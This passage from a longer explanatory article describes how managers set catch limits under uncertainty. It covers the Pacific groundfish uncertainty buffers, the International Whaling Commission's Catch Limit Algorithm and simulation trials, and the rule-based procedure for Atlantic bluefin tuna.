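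The 37% figure is a lower bound, as Ralston and colleagues stress. It covers disagreement about biomass, but the overfishing limit also depends on the fishing rate and on a forecast, both of which they treated as free of error. They also left out the effects of climate and of other species because these are difficult to quantify. Successive assessments of a stock use much of the same data, so they can share errors, and these do not add to sigma because it measures only disagreement between assessments.

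Poorly studied stocks raised a different problem, because their estimates can look more certain than those for well-studied stocks. With good data, a model can estimate quantities such as the natural death rate, and the uncertainty in each one widens the final error range. When data are poor, scientists have to assume values for many of these quantities. The error range then leaves out the uncertainty in those values, which makes it narrower.

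Repeated assessments could not solve this problem, since scientists had assessed fewer than 30% of the stocks in the groundfish plan and several of those only once. The scientific committee agreed that less data could not mean less uncertainty, so it doubled sigma to 0.72 for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it to 1.44 for those with poor data. The committee had no measurements to support the factors of two and four, though the direction of the adjustment is hard to dispute. The council chose a P* of 0.45 for the best-studied stocks and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the others. The resulting cuts were 4% for the best-studied stocks, 17% for those with moderate data and 31% for those with poor data.

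### A larger sigma that grows with age

The council needs to know the error in the overfishing limit, so Privitera-Johnson compared overfishing limits directly, instead of biomass, in *Leveraging what we do not know to quantify uncertainty in fisheries management* (2019). For seven groundfish stocks with at least two recent assessments each, she ran each assessment's model forward for 25 years from 1998, 2003 and 2008, and measured how much the projected limits differed among assessments of the same stock. Sigma was 0.393, or 0.433 when she let the number of young fish vary at random.

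The old method gave only 0.286 for the same assessments. Their estimates of past biomass were fairly consistent, but their estimates of how much boats could safely catch varied more. For darkblotched rockfish, for example, the standard deviation was about 0.23 for projected biomass and 0.48 for projected overfishing limits, both with random variation in young fish. For a few stocks, such as petrale sole, the biomass estimates varied more. Privitera-Johnson expects that even the new figures are too low, because the projections assume that growth and natural death rates will stay constant.

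The council's scientists used a variant of her method. They projected only one year ahead, from 15 different starting years, and got a sigma of 0.439. Since the seven stocks had varied less than the full set in the older kind of analysis, they scaled this up in proportion:

0.439 × (0.389 / 0.342) = 0.50

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) recommended 0.50 as the baseline for well-studied stocks and kept the multiples of two and four for the others. The same one-year projections gave 0.562 when they left out random variation in young fish, according to the Council's *Agenda Item G.3.a Supplemental SSC Presentation 1* (2019). Scaled up in the same way, that figure would have raised the baseline to 0.64 and the cut at a P* of 0.45 from 6% to almost 8%.

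The committee also made sigma grow with the age of the assessment. Until then, as *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments* (2019) pointed out, managers had applied the same sigma however long ago scientists had last assessed a stock. To find the growth rate, scientists ran their models forward from two starting points, the best estimate of biomass and a more pessimistic one. In both runs the boats took the catch that the best estimate allowed. If the stock is really smaller, the same catch removes a larger share of it, so the two runs move further apart each year. The committee turned the result into a simple formula:

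sigma in year n = baseline × (1 + 0.075 × (n − 1))

For a well-studied stock, sigma rises from 0.50 in the first year to 0.84 in the tenth, and the cut at a P* of 0.45 rises from 6.1% to 10.0%. For a stock with moderate data and a P* of 0.40, the cut rises from 22.4% to 34.6%. If that second stock has an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes, its allowed catch in the tenth year is about 1,200 tonnes lower than it would be with a new assessment. Updating the catch records alone does not return sigma to its first-year value. Fishers therefore have a financial reason to want new assessments, even though the results may be unfavorable. Sigma stays at 2 for stocks with poor data, because their overfishing limits do not change from year to year.

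The council adopted the new values in 2019. In *Agenda Item D.5.a NMFS Report 1* (2019), the National Marine Fisheries Service expected lower catch limits for some stocks in 2021–22, and the largest buffer increases for stocks that scientists knew little about or rarely assessed.

Advisers have since looked for ways to include ecosystem conditions in the calculation. The CCIEA Team (2024), scientists who study the California Current ecosystem, listed three options for using their risk ratings: to inform sigma, to inform P*, or to change how fast sigma grows. These options could produce the same catch limit, but different people would make the decision. Scientists would raise sigma if they judged that poor ocean conditions made the estimate less reliable, while the council would lower P* if it chose to take less risk under those conditions.

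### What the buffer leaves uncovered

P* limits how often the catch exceeds the overfishing limit, but not by how much. With a sigma of 0.5 and a P* of 0.45, there is about a 7% chance that the catch limit is more than double the true overfishing limit. With a sigma of 2 and the same P*, that chance is 32%, and lowering P* to 0.40 only reduces it to 27%. To reduce that chance to 7% for a poorly studied stock, the council would have to cut the catch by about 90%. So a stock with poor data gets a larger buffer but still has a much higher risk of severe overfishing.

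The formula also assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If assessments overstated overfishing limits by the 11.5% that Edgar and colleagues found for biomass, the 6% buffer set by a sigma of 0.5 and a P* of 0.45 would be smaller than the bias, and the real probability of overfishing would be 54%. If the estimate were double the true value, as it roughly was for northern cod in the late 1980s, the probability would be about 90%.

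New England has had errors of this size. Wiedenmann and Jensen (2019), in *Could recent overfishing of New England groundfish have been prevented?*, examined stocks for which managers had set target catches above the level that defines overfishing. Many of the targets were so high that catching the full amount would have caused the stocks to collapse. Cutting those targets by 6% would have done little to protect the stocks.

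Buffers do help in simulations, where the researcher knows the true size of the stock. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* compared how well overfished stocks recover under more than 80 harvest control rules. Some combinations of buffers and biomass reference points gave a better trade-off between risk and catch than other rules. This makes sense because a buffer depends on how uncertain the estimate is and applies even to a healthy stock, whereas a sloping rule lowers the fishing rate only once the estimate has fallen.

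Managers can also combine them by making P* depend on the biomass. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Fine-tuning the ABC control rule for Mid-Atlantic fisheries* compared fixed values of P* with values that fall in steps or along a ramp as the stock shrinks. The ramps were more cautious when the stock was low, but they made catches somewhat more variable, especially where P* changed quickly with biomass. For summer flounder, which was below its target, they also meant considerably less catch in the short term than the alternatives, so the users of a depleted stock are the first to lose catch. One of the gentler compromises still combined relatively high catches with a low risk of overfishing.

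### Whether a fixed reduction is enough

Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018) make the most direct challenge to buffers. In *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, they argue that neither a fixed percentage cut nor the standard economic theory of fishing can prevent collapse when managers measure the stock poorly.

The economic theory recommends constant escapement, which means letting the same number of fish escape the nets every year. Boats take everything above the target biomass and nothing when the stock is below it. W. J. Reed proved in 1979 that, under fairly general assumptions, natural fluctuations in the stock do not change the best target. Later economists added measurement error and concluded that managers should sometimes respond to greater uncertainty by allowing a larger catch. Memarzadeh and Boettiger trace this surprising result to an assumption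 in one influential paper. To make the problem solvable, the paper assumed that managers know exactly how many fish remain at the end of each season, which removes most of the measurement error it was meant to study.

They avoided the shortcut by using a method from robotics called a partially observed Markov decision process. Instead of treating the latest measurement as the truth, the method keeps a probability for every possible stock size. It updates these probabilities after each measurement and catch, then chooses the catch with the best expected long-run result. Suppose the target is 50 and surveys four years in a row give 51, 54, 49 and 51. If the next survey gives 75, constant escapement allows a catch of 25. The robotics method allows less, because a sudden jump after four steady years is more likely to be partly an error.

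Memarzadeh and Boettiger ran 100 simulations of a stock with logistic growth under each of three strategies: constant escapement, a fishing rate fixed at 80% of the rate for maximum sustainable yield, and the robotics method. Without measurement error, constant escapement and the robotics method did almost equally well, while the 80% rate let the average stock fall well below the target. With a measurement error of 15%, constant escapement did worst. It drove the stock to extinction in many runs because a few overestimates in a row permitted enormous catches. The 80% rate did better but still let stocks decline. The robotics method kept the average stock near the target and produced the most valuable catch.

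An error of 15% is modest compared with the 37% that Ralston and colleagues found between assessments. The simulations also support overestimating sigma rather than underestimating it. The robotics method lost almost nothing by assuming a 15% error when there was none, but constant escapement, which assumes no error, lost a great deal when there was some. This is because managers can make up for a catch that was too small, apart from some lost income, but they can't bring back an extinct stock.

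Defenders of the Pacific system can answer that the council does not use the fixed reduction tested here. The simulated managers allowed fishing at 80% of the full rate however few fish were left, while the real council cuts much further for depleted stocks. In 2011, when canary rockfish was rebuilding, its annual catch limit was 17% of the overfishing limit. The uncertainty buffer alone would have set it at 96%. But for healthy, well-studied stocks, the real buffer is much smaller than the 20% that failed in the simulations.

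The simulated managers also applied their simple rules to raw measurements. Real assessments fit a model to the whole history of catches and surveys, so one surprising survey moves the estimate less than the jump from 51 to 75 would suggest. Existing practice therefore has part of the advantage that Memarzadeh and Boettiger attribute to their method, but not all of it, because the buffer ignores how the estimate has changed. A well-studied stock gets the same 6% buffer in its first year whether the new assessment confirms the last estimate or raises it by half.

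The simpler rule is also more practical, at least for now. Anyone can check a buffer with a calculator, which helps when the crews of hundreds of boats have to accept the result. The robotics method takes heavy computation even for a stock modeled with a single number, and its result depends on all past measurements, so nobody can draw it as one line on a chart. Memarzadeh and Boettiger reply that computing difficulties are no excuse for poor management and that the algorithms are improving quickly. They may be right about the computing, but fishers would still have to trust a catch limit they couldn't work out themselves.

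A more basic limitation is that Memarzadeh and Boettiger's simulated manager knows the stock's growth equation exactly and is uncertain only about the number of fish. They list uncertainty about the model and its parameters among the problems still to solve. A method that weighs every measurement correctly under one model can still recommend the wrong catch if that model is wrong. In the northern cod collapse, scientists were wrong about how catch rates change with the size of the stock, and they still disagree about how many of the fish died naturally.

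## Whales: a rule tested against many possible stocks

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. Its scientists then spent eight years developing a rule that would set safe limits even if they never agreed on a model of the whales. They tested it on simulated stocks, each built on different assumptions.

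### The reasons for the pause

From 1974, the International Whaling Commission sorted whale stocks into three classes by abundance and set catch limits accordingly, but its scientists often could not agree on the information this required. In *The 'moratorium'*, the Commission gives both this difficulty and differing attitudes to whaling as reasons for the pause in commercial whaling. Hammond and Donovan (2024), in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, state the scientific reason more strongly, saying that uncertainty made it impossible to calculate safe limits with the methods then available.

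How much the uncertainty drove the vote is disputed. *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (Goodman, 2017) points out that the Commission's scientists never advised that conservation required a moratorium, and describes how anti-whaling countries joined until there was a three-quarters majority for one. Goodman has long served on Japan's delegation, so he is a party to the dispute. But if attitudes to whaling were part of the reason for the vote, a better rule could remove only the part due to uncertainty.

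The 1982 decision allowed for limits above zero after a scientific review due by 1990. The scientists recognized that their data were poor and would probably stay poor, so the new rule had to work despite that. Japan's RMP Team's *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales* lists the three objectives the Commission agreed on: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock below some chosen level, and the highest yield that can continue. These objectives conflict, since a permanent limit of zero would satisfy the first two but not the third.

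The result was the Revised Management Procedure. Its core is the Catch Limit Algorithm, which calculates the limit for a single area. The scientists tested several candidates on simulated stocks and in 1991 chose Justin Cooke's.

### The Catch Limit Algorithm

In *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm*, Huseby and Aldrin (2006) describe the calculation as they programmed it for the Norwegian Computing Center from the Commission's specification. Its two inputs are the number of whales caught each year since whaling began and a series of survey estimates of the total number of whales, with the error in each estimate and the correlations between them. It does not use commercial catch rates, which had misled the scientists assessing northern cod.

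The algorithm contains a simple population model:

P(t+1) = P(t) − C(t) + 1.4184 × μ × P(t) × (1 − (P(t)/P(0))²)

Here P(t) is the number of whales at the start of year t, C(t) is that year's catch, P(0) is the number before whaling, and μ is the productivity of the stock. The formula is close to the logistic one for fish, but its squared term makes the surplus peak at about 58% of the original stock instead of 50%. The model ignores age and sex.

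Nobody knows μ, or what fraction of the original stock is left. (Call that fraction D.) A value for each, together with the catch record, is enough to reconstruct the whole history of the stock. The surveys may also be biased, so the algorithm includes a third unknown, b, the ratio of the survey estimate to the true number. It starts by treating all values within fixed ranges as equally likely. Huseby and Aldrin give these as the typical settings:

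| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Productivity, μ | 0 to 0.05 |
| Fraction of the original stock left, D | 0 to 1 |
| Survey bias, b | 0 to 1.6667 |
| Power applied to the survey evidence | 1/16 |
| Protection level | 0.54 |
| Slope of the catch formula | 3 |
| Percentile that becomes the limit | 0.4102 |

The algorithm next weights each combination of μ, D and b by how well it fits the surveys. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, a combination that fits the surveys ten times better than another has its relative probability multiplied by ten. The algorithm raises that factor to the power 1/16, so the relative probability rises by only about 15%. This has the same effect as quadrupling the standard error of every survey.

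This discards a lot of information, but it stops the limit from jumping after each new count, which can differ sharply from the last. Havforskningsinstituttet, Norway's marine research institute, reports survey estimates for minke whales in one area of 10,991 for 2008–2013 and 37,020 for 2014–2019, each with an error of about 26%. Even at the highest productivity the algorithm considers, a stock could grow by only about half in six years. Whales probably moved into the area, and a rule that accepted the second count without adjustment would have counted them as population growth.

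For each combination, the algorithm then calculates a catch:

- If D is 0.54 or less, the catch is zero.
- If D is above 0.54, the catch is 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P, where P is the present number of whales.

The table applies this formula to an invented stock that had 20,000 whales before whaling and has a μ of 0.02.

| Whales now | D | Natural growth in a year | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 552 |
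| 16,000 | 0.8 | 163 | 250 |
| 14,000 | 0.7 | 203 | 134 |
| 12,000 | 0.6 | 218 | 43 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 213 | 0 |

Growth equals catch at about 15,000 whales, or 75% of the original stock. This percentage is the same for any μ, because growth and catch both rise in proportion to μ. The protection level of 54% is much stricter than the limits in most fisheries, such as Australia's minimum of 20%.

The last step turns many possible catches into one limit. The algorithm ranks the catches from smallest to largest and takes the one 41.02% of the way up, counted by probability. Suppose ten equally likely histories give catches of 0, 0, 0, 20, 45, 60, 90, 120, 170 and 240 whales. The limit is the fifth value, 45, although the average is almost 75. If a new survey put two more histories below the protection level, half the probability would be at zero and the limit would be zero too. Because 41.02%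 is below one half, a wider spread of possibilities generally lowers the limit, as with P* for Pacific groundfish.

A stock that nobody has surveyed also gets a limit of zero. With every value of D from 0 to 1 equally likely, there is a 54% chance that the stock is below the protection level. A chance of 41.02% is enough to close the hunt. Whalers therefore need surveys before they can catch anything. The experts at Lysekil had asked for less in their fishing guidelines.

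The limits are small compared with those for fish. In 2019 Japan's team calculated limits of 174 sei whales out of an estimated 34,718; 187 Bryde's whales out of 34,473; and 180 minke whales out of 20,513. Each limit is between 0.5% and 0.9% of the estimated number. The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1998 that a limit of this kind should cover all whales that people kill, including those that die in fishing nets or are hit by ships.

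### Simulated stocks and the tuning level

Fisheries scientists test the algorithm with a method called management strategy evaluation. They start with an operating model, a computer model that stands in for the real stock. They know how many whales the model contains, but they don't give the algorithm that number. They simulate a survey by adding random error to the true number, give the algorithm the survey result and the catch record, and subtract the catch it allows from the simulated stock. The operating model then simulates a year of births and natural deaths. The scientists repeat these steps for 100 simulated years, run the century again with different random errors, and then switch to another operating model.

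At the end of each simulation, scientists compare results such as how many whales remain, how low the stock fell, how many whales were caught and how much the catch limit varied. According to Hammond and Donovan, the tests covered uncertainty about how whale populations grow and errors in both catch and abundance data. The operating models, which simulated the stocks, were more detailed than the algorithm's own model, so the algorithm was tested on stocks that its model described incorrectly.

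This made progress possible without an agreed model. A scientist who thinks whales breed slowly and one who thinks they breed quickly can each look at the results under their own assumption. If the rule does well enough in both cases, they can both support it without settling how fast whales breed. They still have to agree on which cases to test and what counts as doing well.

The policy choice comes in through a single number, the tuning level. The scientists use one standard test, a simulated stock with a maximum sustainable yield of only 1% a year of its mature whales. They adjust the algorithm, traditionally by changing the percentile, until the median simulated stock ends the century at a chosen fraction of its original size. The choices are 60%, 66% and 72%. (The protection level is also a matter of policy, but the Commission fixed it for everyone.)

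A higher tuning level leaves more whales in the sea. *Fin whale Balaenoptera physalus*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, gives a total catch of 150 fin whales at a level of 0.6 and 91 at 0.72. It also reports that the Commission's scientists found every level from 0.6 to 0.72 precautionary, so a government can choose 0.6 and allow a catch 65% larger than at 0.72. Japan uses 0.6, as do Norway and Iceland for their minke whales.

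The tuning level of 0.6 identifies a version of the rule and is a poor forecast of where a real stock will end up. It is the fraction of carrying capacity, the stock's natural maximum, that one very slow-growing simulated stock reaches after 100 years. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, in *Minke whale Balaenoptera acutorostrata*, explains it as keeping the stock at 60% of carrying capacity in the long term. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006) extended the simulations to 300 years to let the stock come closer to a stable level. With a slope of 3, the algorithm's formulas balance at 75%, so a stock at 60% after a century should still be growing if the surveys are informative by then.

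### Dividing a limit when stock boundaries are unknown

The algorithm treats all the whales in an area as one stock. If the area contains two, whalers could take the entire catch from the smaller one. In a hypothetical area with 9,000 whales of one stock and 1,000 of another, a catch limit of 100 would let whalers kill 10% of the smaller stock in a year, far more than it can replace.

The procedure therefore sets limits for Small Areas. Hammond and Donovan define these as areas known to contain only one stock, or several stocks so well mixed that whalers can catch them only in proportion to their numbers. The less scientists know about stock boundaries, the more Small Areas they draw. Managers can also calculate one limit for a larger area and divide it among the Small Areas in proportion to the number of whales in each. This method, which the Commission calls catch-cascading, is an allocation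 key that spreads the catch without anyone having to know the stock boundaries.

The scientists use further simulations to choose between these options. For Bryde's whales in the western North Pacific, the International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Implementation Reviews and Simulation Trials* (2020) describes operating models with two stocks that either stay apart or mix in a middle zone. The scientists also varied the position of the boundaries, the size of past catches, survey error and the whales' productivity.

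They graded each option in ten low-productivity trials against the algorithm's performance on an equivalent single stock. For each trial, they simulated the single stock over a century 100 times at each of two tuning levels, 0.60 and 0.72, and took the 5th percentile of the results. An option was acceptable if it beat the 0.72 result on either of two measures, the stock's final size or its lowest point relative to a stock without whaling. It was borderline if it beat only the 0.60 result. The table gives the grades under one of the two survey plans, with median yearly catches over the century.

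| How managers set the limits | Acceptable | Borderline | Total catch | Catch in the western zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for the western, middle and eastern zones | 10 | 0 | 136 | 49 |
| West and middle as one area, with all its catch taken in the west | 4 | 6 | 151 | 127 |
| West and middle together, divided by abundance | 8 | 2 | 151 | 72 |
| West separately, middle and east divided by abundance | 5 | 5 | 148 | 48 |
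| All three together, divided by abundance | 4 | 6 | 165 | 76 |

The safest option gives the smallest total catch, and the largest catch comes with six borderline grades. The second and third options have the same total catch. Dividing that catch by abundance reduces the borderline grades from six to two, but it also moves much of the hunt away from the western zone, which is nearest to Japan. None of the options failed a trial. The scientists judged the borderline results only marginally short of acceptable and approved all five options. *A revision of the catch limits for western North Pacific sei and Bryde's whales*, a later paper by Japan's RMP Team, treats the western and middle zones as one Small Area, as in the second option, and calculates a catch limit of 154.

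Assumptions about stock boundaries can affect a catch limit more than the tuning level does. In 2019 Japan's team treated all North Pacific sei whales as one stock and calculated the limit of 174. Outside scientists who reviewed the work noted that few genetic samples came from the waters near Japan, and proposed counting only the whales west of 170°E. The team later adopted that smaller area, with an estimated 15,455 whales, and the limit fell by 68%, to 56. New survey estimates account for some of that drop. By comparison, the limit for Iceland's fin whales is 39% lower at a tuning level of 0.72 than at 0.6.

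### When a new survey does not arrive

Scientists normally have to calculate a new limit within six years of the last one. If they have no new approved count, a phase-out rule reduces the limit. Iceland's advice for 2026 reduced the limit by 20%. Fog and ice had kept a 2024 survey from properly covering the main fin whale feeding grounds off West Iceland and East Greenland, and the responsible scientific committees had not finished reviewing the estimates.

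Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute forgot to apply the reduction for old data when it first published its minke whale advice. Its *Correction to newly published minke whale advice* lowered the figure from 168 whales to 134. Because the rule had been written down in advance, fixing the mistake took only arithmetic, and nobody had to argue about whether old data justified a reduction.

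The phase-out is harsher than the Pacific groundfish buffer, which grows as an assessment ages, but it gives whalers the same kind of reason to pay for surveys. It also gives opponents of whaling a reason to delay approval of a survey, since the limit falls during the delay.

A reason to pay for surveys may not be enough to keep them going. Norway's approach needs new abundance estimates every six years, and *Previous, current and future monitoring and management of common minke whales* describes the ship surveys used to produce them as no longer economically viable.

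### What the simulations can miss

A simulation tests a rule only against the problems its designers included. In 1994 the Commission recorded that it had learned of large unreported Soviet catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. The tests had allowed for errors in the catch record, but nobody could have known whether the allowance was large enough. The Commission asked its scientists to investigate the old records and work out what the findings meant for each species' trials, which they could do because the deception had come to light.

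When researchers simulated sudden mass deaths of whales, a few stocks came close to extinction at every tuning level they tried. Someone has to decide how plausible such a trial is, and people with a stake in the result may disagree. Japan's team considers some hypotheses in the Commission's trials closer to speculation than to science, and uses only those it finds reasonably supported by data. For this reason, in 2019 it left out the hypothesis that there are five sei whale stocks.

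The grading system compares an option with the same algorithm on a simpler stock, so an assumption that harms both equally will not lower the grade. The grade is also based on the worst 5% of runs. If a disaster wiped out the stock in two runs out of a hundred, the grade would probably stay the same.

Managers can also change how they use a rule after it has passed its tests. Norway lets whalers carry unused quota forward within a six-year period and catch it anywhere in a large management area. In its advice for 2026, Havforskningsinstituttet supported continuing this for now. But it proposed that the Commission's scientists run new simulations of the practice, and that Norway consider changes before the next basic quota takes effect in 2028.

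### Adopted in 1994 and still unused

The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* accepted the finished procedure in 1994 but barred its immediate use. Governments first had to complete a wider scheme, including inspectors and observers who could detect unreported catches, and write all of it into the Commission's binding rules. The resolution also confirmed that the moratorium remained in force.

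The governments never completed the scheme. They argued about observers, DNA registers, who would pay, animal welfare, and whether adopting the scheme should mean lifting the moratorium at all. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the moratorium. It received 23 votes in favor and 29 against, with 5 abstentions, and needed a three-quarters majority to pass. A year later the working group reported that the talks were at an impasse. The scientists had largely solved the problem they were given, but no catch formula could resolve the disagreement among many of the governments that had to approve the result over whether anyone should hunt whales.

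Three whaling countries have used the Commission's science without its approval. Norway stopped hunting minke whales in 1988 and resumed in 1993, with quotas calculated by the Commission's methods. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, under catch limits from its own team. Iceland's marine institute uses the algorithm to advise on fin and minke whale catches. These countries and their advisers now choose the tuning level themselves and decide how closely to follow the rest of the procedure.

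Norway's experience is only a weak test of the algorithm. High North News reported that Norwegian boats caught 415 minke whales in 2024 from a quota of 1,157. If the stock stays healthy, that may be because the quota was safe or because the boats caught only about a third of it.

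## Atlantic bluefin tuna: catch limits without an agreed stock size

The whale rule needs survey estimates of the total number of whales. Scientists have no total that they trust for Atlantic bluefin tuna as a whole, so the tuna rule uses only signs of whether the fish is becoming more or less abundant. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted the rule in 2022 and amended it in 2023. In the preamble to the amended version, ICCAT (2023) recalled that it "often had difficulties in deciding the Total Allowable Catch" and that its scientists had struggled to give robust advice, partly because the data were poor.

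### Why assessments could not settle the stock size

Scientists estimate the size of a stock partly from how much boats have caught, and nobody knows how much bluefin they caught. ICCAT's *BFT-Bluefin tuna (Thunnus thynnus)* lists a total catch of 62,639 tonnes for 2007, of which 28,234 tonnes (45%) is an estimate that scientists added for unreported fish. Its table contains similar additions for every year from 2000 to 2006, but none after 2007.

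Mistaken catch figures can lead to a stock estimate that includes fish that never existed. If the figures show that a stock survived enormous catches, a model may fit them by estimating that many more young fish were born. ICCAT's *Report of the Second 2026 Intersessional Meeting* (2026), by bluefin specialists, describes a surge of young eastern fish from 1990 to the early 2000s that coincides with a period of known illegal fishing. The specialists aren't sure the surge was real, and whether it was affects how productive they think the stock can be.

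The number of old fish is also hard to estimate. If boats catch few very large tuna, there may be few left, or the boats may be missing them. Scientists could determine total biomass with the eastern model only by assuming that at least one fleet catches the largest fish as readily as medium-sized ones. They made this assumption for the Norwegian boats of earlier decades, and it largely determined the estimated size of the whole stock. In the western model, leaving out one type of data strongly changed the estimated biomass.

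ICCAT therefore lists the maximum sustainable yield of both stocks as unknown. The scientists are more confident about the fishing rate, because that result barely changed when they altered the models. In 2024 the rate was 73% of their benchmark in the east and 69% in the west, with less than a 2% chance of overfishing in either. (The full scientific committee had not yet adopted these results.)

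### Tuna that cross the dividing line

Western bluefin spawn in the Gulf of Mexico and eastern bluefin in the Mediterranean, but they mix in the Atlantic. ICCAT sets a separate catch limit for each side of 45 degrees west, the boundary given in The Fisherman's *Bluefin Tuna*. The limits apply to areas, although the goal is to protect stocks. Suppose 2% of the fish caught in the east were born in the west. At the present eastern limit of 48,403 tonnes, that would be 968 tonnes of western fish, almost a third of the western limit.

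Mixing also makes the data harder to interpret. If boats in the west catch more tuna, the western stock may have grown, or more eastern fish may have crossed the Atlantic. In July 2026 the bluefin scientists suggested that eastern fish in the west could explain patterns that earlier assessments had attributed to births in the western stock.

Scientists can identify a tuna's origin from its genes or the chemistry of its ear bones, but the methods do not always agree. One set of genetic markers assigns more fish to the western stock than another does. The scientists also tried to fit a single model to both stocks, but in 2026 they judged it unready for use because the data conflicted and the fits were unstable.

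Countries have a financial interest in what research on mixing finds. The Log's *U.S. Wins Historic Bluefin Tuna Quota Increase at ICCAT Meeting* reported that further study could lead to a new balance between eastern and western catches, which American fishers have long wanted.

### From ten indices to two catch limits

The rule starts with ten indices, five for each area. Some come from scientific surveys, which count schools from the air or collect newly hatched tuna to estimate how many adults spawned. The others are catch rates from fishing. The percentages below are calculated from the weights in ICCAT's 2023 text.

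| Eastern index | Weight | Western index | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| French aerial survey | 20% | Gulf of Mexico larval survey | 11% |
| Mediterranean larval survey | 24% | US rod-and-reel catch rate | 21% |
| Balearic aerial survey | 16% | Gulf of Mexico longline catch rate | 11% |
| Moroccan and Portuguese trap catch rate | 21% | Japanese longline catch rate | 33% |
| Japanese longline catch rate | 20% | Canadian catch rate off Nova Scotia | 24% |

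Scientists scale each index so that it averages 1 over a period when it looked fairly stable. They then take a weighted average of the five indices, giving less weight to noisier ones and leaving out any that are missing that year. Finally, they average the result over the latest three years, which are 2022 to 2024 for a limit that starts in 2026.

Surveys make up about 60% of the eastern average but only 11% of the western one. The western figure is so low because the scientists tripled the weights of three catch rates to avoid a steep drop in the western limit during the 2030s in their simulations. The change makes the limit steadier but more dependent on the kind of data that misled scientists about northern cod.

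Catch limits can also affect catch rates. When countries received larger quotas, the Japanese fleet extended its season to use them, and the scientists think this may explain a change in where it fishes. If the boats now fish at different times and places, a change in their catch rate may be weak evidence about the stock.

ICCAT (2022) set out the next step in a draft of the procedure:

limit = catch in 2020 × (index now / index in 2017) × multiplier

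The 2020 catch was 35,032 tonnes for the east and 2,269 for the west. If the index falls below 1, the scientists multiply the result by the index again, so the limit falls faster than the index. An index of 0.8, for example, reduces the limit by a further 20%.

The formula does not use an estimate of biomass. The same index would give the same limit whether the eastern stock were 200,000 or 600,000 tonnes. Whether that limit is safe depends on the multiplier, which the scientists chose by simulation. In the east, the multiplier rises from 1.24 in 2021 to 2.05 in 2025 and then stays there, while in the west it falls from 0.81 to 0.59 by 2028.

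Before the limit takes effect, the scientists reduce the change from the previous limit. They divide the new limit by the old one, take the square root, and multiply the old limit by the result. If the formula halves the limit, for instance, they cut it by only 29%, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. No limit may rise by more than 20% or fall by more than 35% from one period to the next, except that the largest permitted cut for the first period was 10%. The scientists also ignore changes smaller than 1,000 tonnes in the east or 50 tonnes in the west.

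Each limit lasts three years, and countries divide it by set percentages. Norway, for example, gets 0.95% of the eastern limit, or 461 tonnes a year, according to Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*.

### Forty-eight simulated versions of the tuna

The scientists tested the rule with management strategy evaluation, the method used for whales. They built 48 operating models covering different assumptions, for example about past births and how the number of young fish depends on the number of adults. They ran each one 48 times over 30 years, ending in 2052. ICCAT set two probability targets for the simulated stocks:

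- Each stock must have at least a 60% chance of being neither overfished nor subject to overfishing, with year 30 as the main test.
- Neither stock may have more than a 15% chance of falling below its biomass limit at any time from year 11 to year 30. The limit is 40% of the spawning biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

The second target leaves out the first ten years because some simulated stocks start depleted and need time to recover. That is reasonable for testing whether a rule can rebuild a stock, but the 15% figure therefore gives no assurance about the first decade, which includes the years covered by the limits now in force.

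The biomass limit also changes, because it is based on how large the stock would be with no fishing, given the births in the simulation. If fewer tuna are born, the limit falls, and a smaller stock can pass the test. Canada's lower limit for northern cod raised the same problem.

The 2022 draft gave multipliers for a 60%, 65% or 70% chance of a healthy stock. With three-year periods, choosing 70% instead of 60% would eventually have lowered the catch limits by about a fifth at the same index, before the caps were applied. ICCAT chose 60%, a decision about risk much like the one whaling countries make when they choose a tuning level.

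### When the rule may be set aside

A rule can fail if the real stock behaves like none of the simulated ones. ICCAT therefore added an exceptional-circumstances protocol, a list of findings that allow it to depart from the rule:

- The combined index for either area falls outside the range that contained 95% of the simulated values. Other evidence also counts if it shows the stock or fishery in a state that the simulations did not treat as plausible, and if it would make a meaningful difference to the limit.
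- Three or more of the ten indices are missing in one year, or two or more are missing for two years in a row.
- The catch in either area is at least 20% above the limit from the rule.

ICCAT's scientific committee checks for these findings every year. A finding suspends the rule only if the committee also decides that it makes the rule's limit unusable or unwise. The committee then advises governments on alternatives. If the committee sees signs of decline but governments cannot agree on what to do, the limit for the affected area falls by 10% the following year.

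This default prevents a deadlock from leaving the catch unchanged. But 10% is a small cut when the stock is in serious decline, and governments that want to keep fishing could prefer it to what the scientists recommend.

The conditions for missing data are easy to check, and one of them is close to being met. The scientists rejected the Moroccan and Portuguese trap data for 2023 and 2024 because fishing operations had changed substantially. If one more index had been missing in both years, they would have had to consider whether the rule could still be used.

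Evidence of an implausible stock is much harder to judge. The first difficult case came from a new estimate of the western stock by close-kin mark-recapture, in which scientists compare the DNA of sampled fish to find close relatives. The smaller the stock, the more related pairs a sample will contain, so the number of pairs indicates the number of adults. The method does not need the old catch records.

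According to ICCAT (2025), the bluefin scientists met in France in April 2025 and agreed that the estimate addressed the key uncertainty in the simulations, but did not decide whether it was an exceptional circumstance. When they added it to the operating models, the median western stock in 2016 rose from about 70% to about 100% of the biomass that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The new biomass estimates were still within the tested range, but they shifted the balance among the simulated stocks enough to change the limits. The full committee could not reach a consensus either, so it gave governments two sets of figures, one from the adopted rule and one from a version retuned with the new estimate.

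### The limits since 2023

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025, adopted rule | 40,570 t | 2,726 t |
| 2026–2028, adopted rule | 48,403 t | 2,568 t |
| 2026–2028, retuned rule | 45,191 t | 2,963 t |
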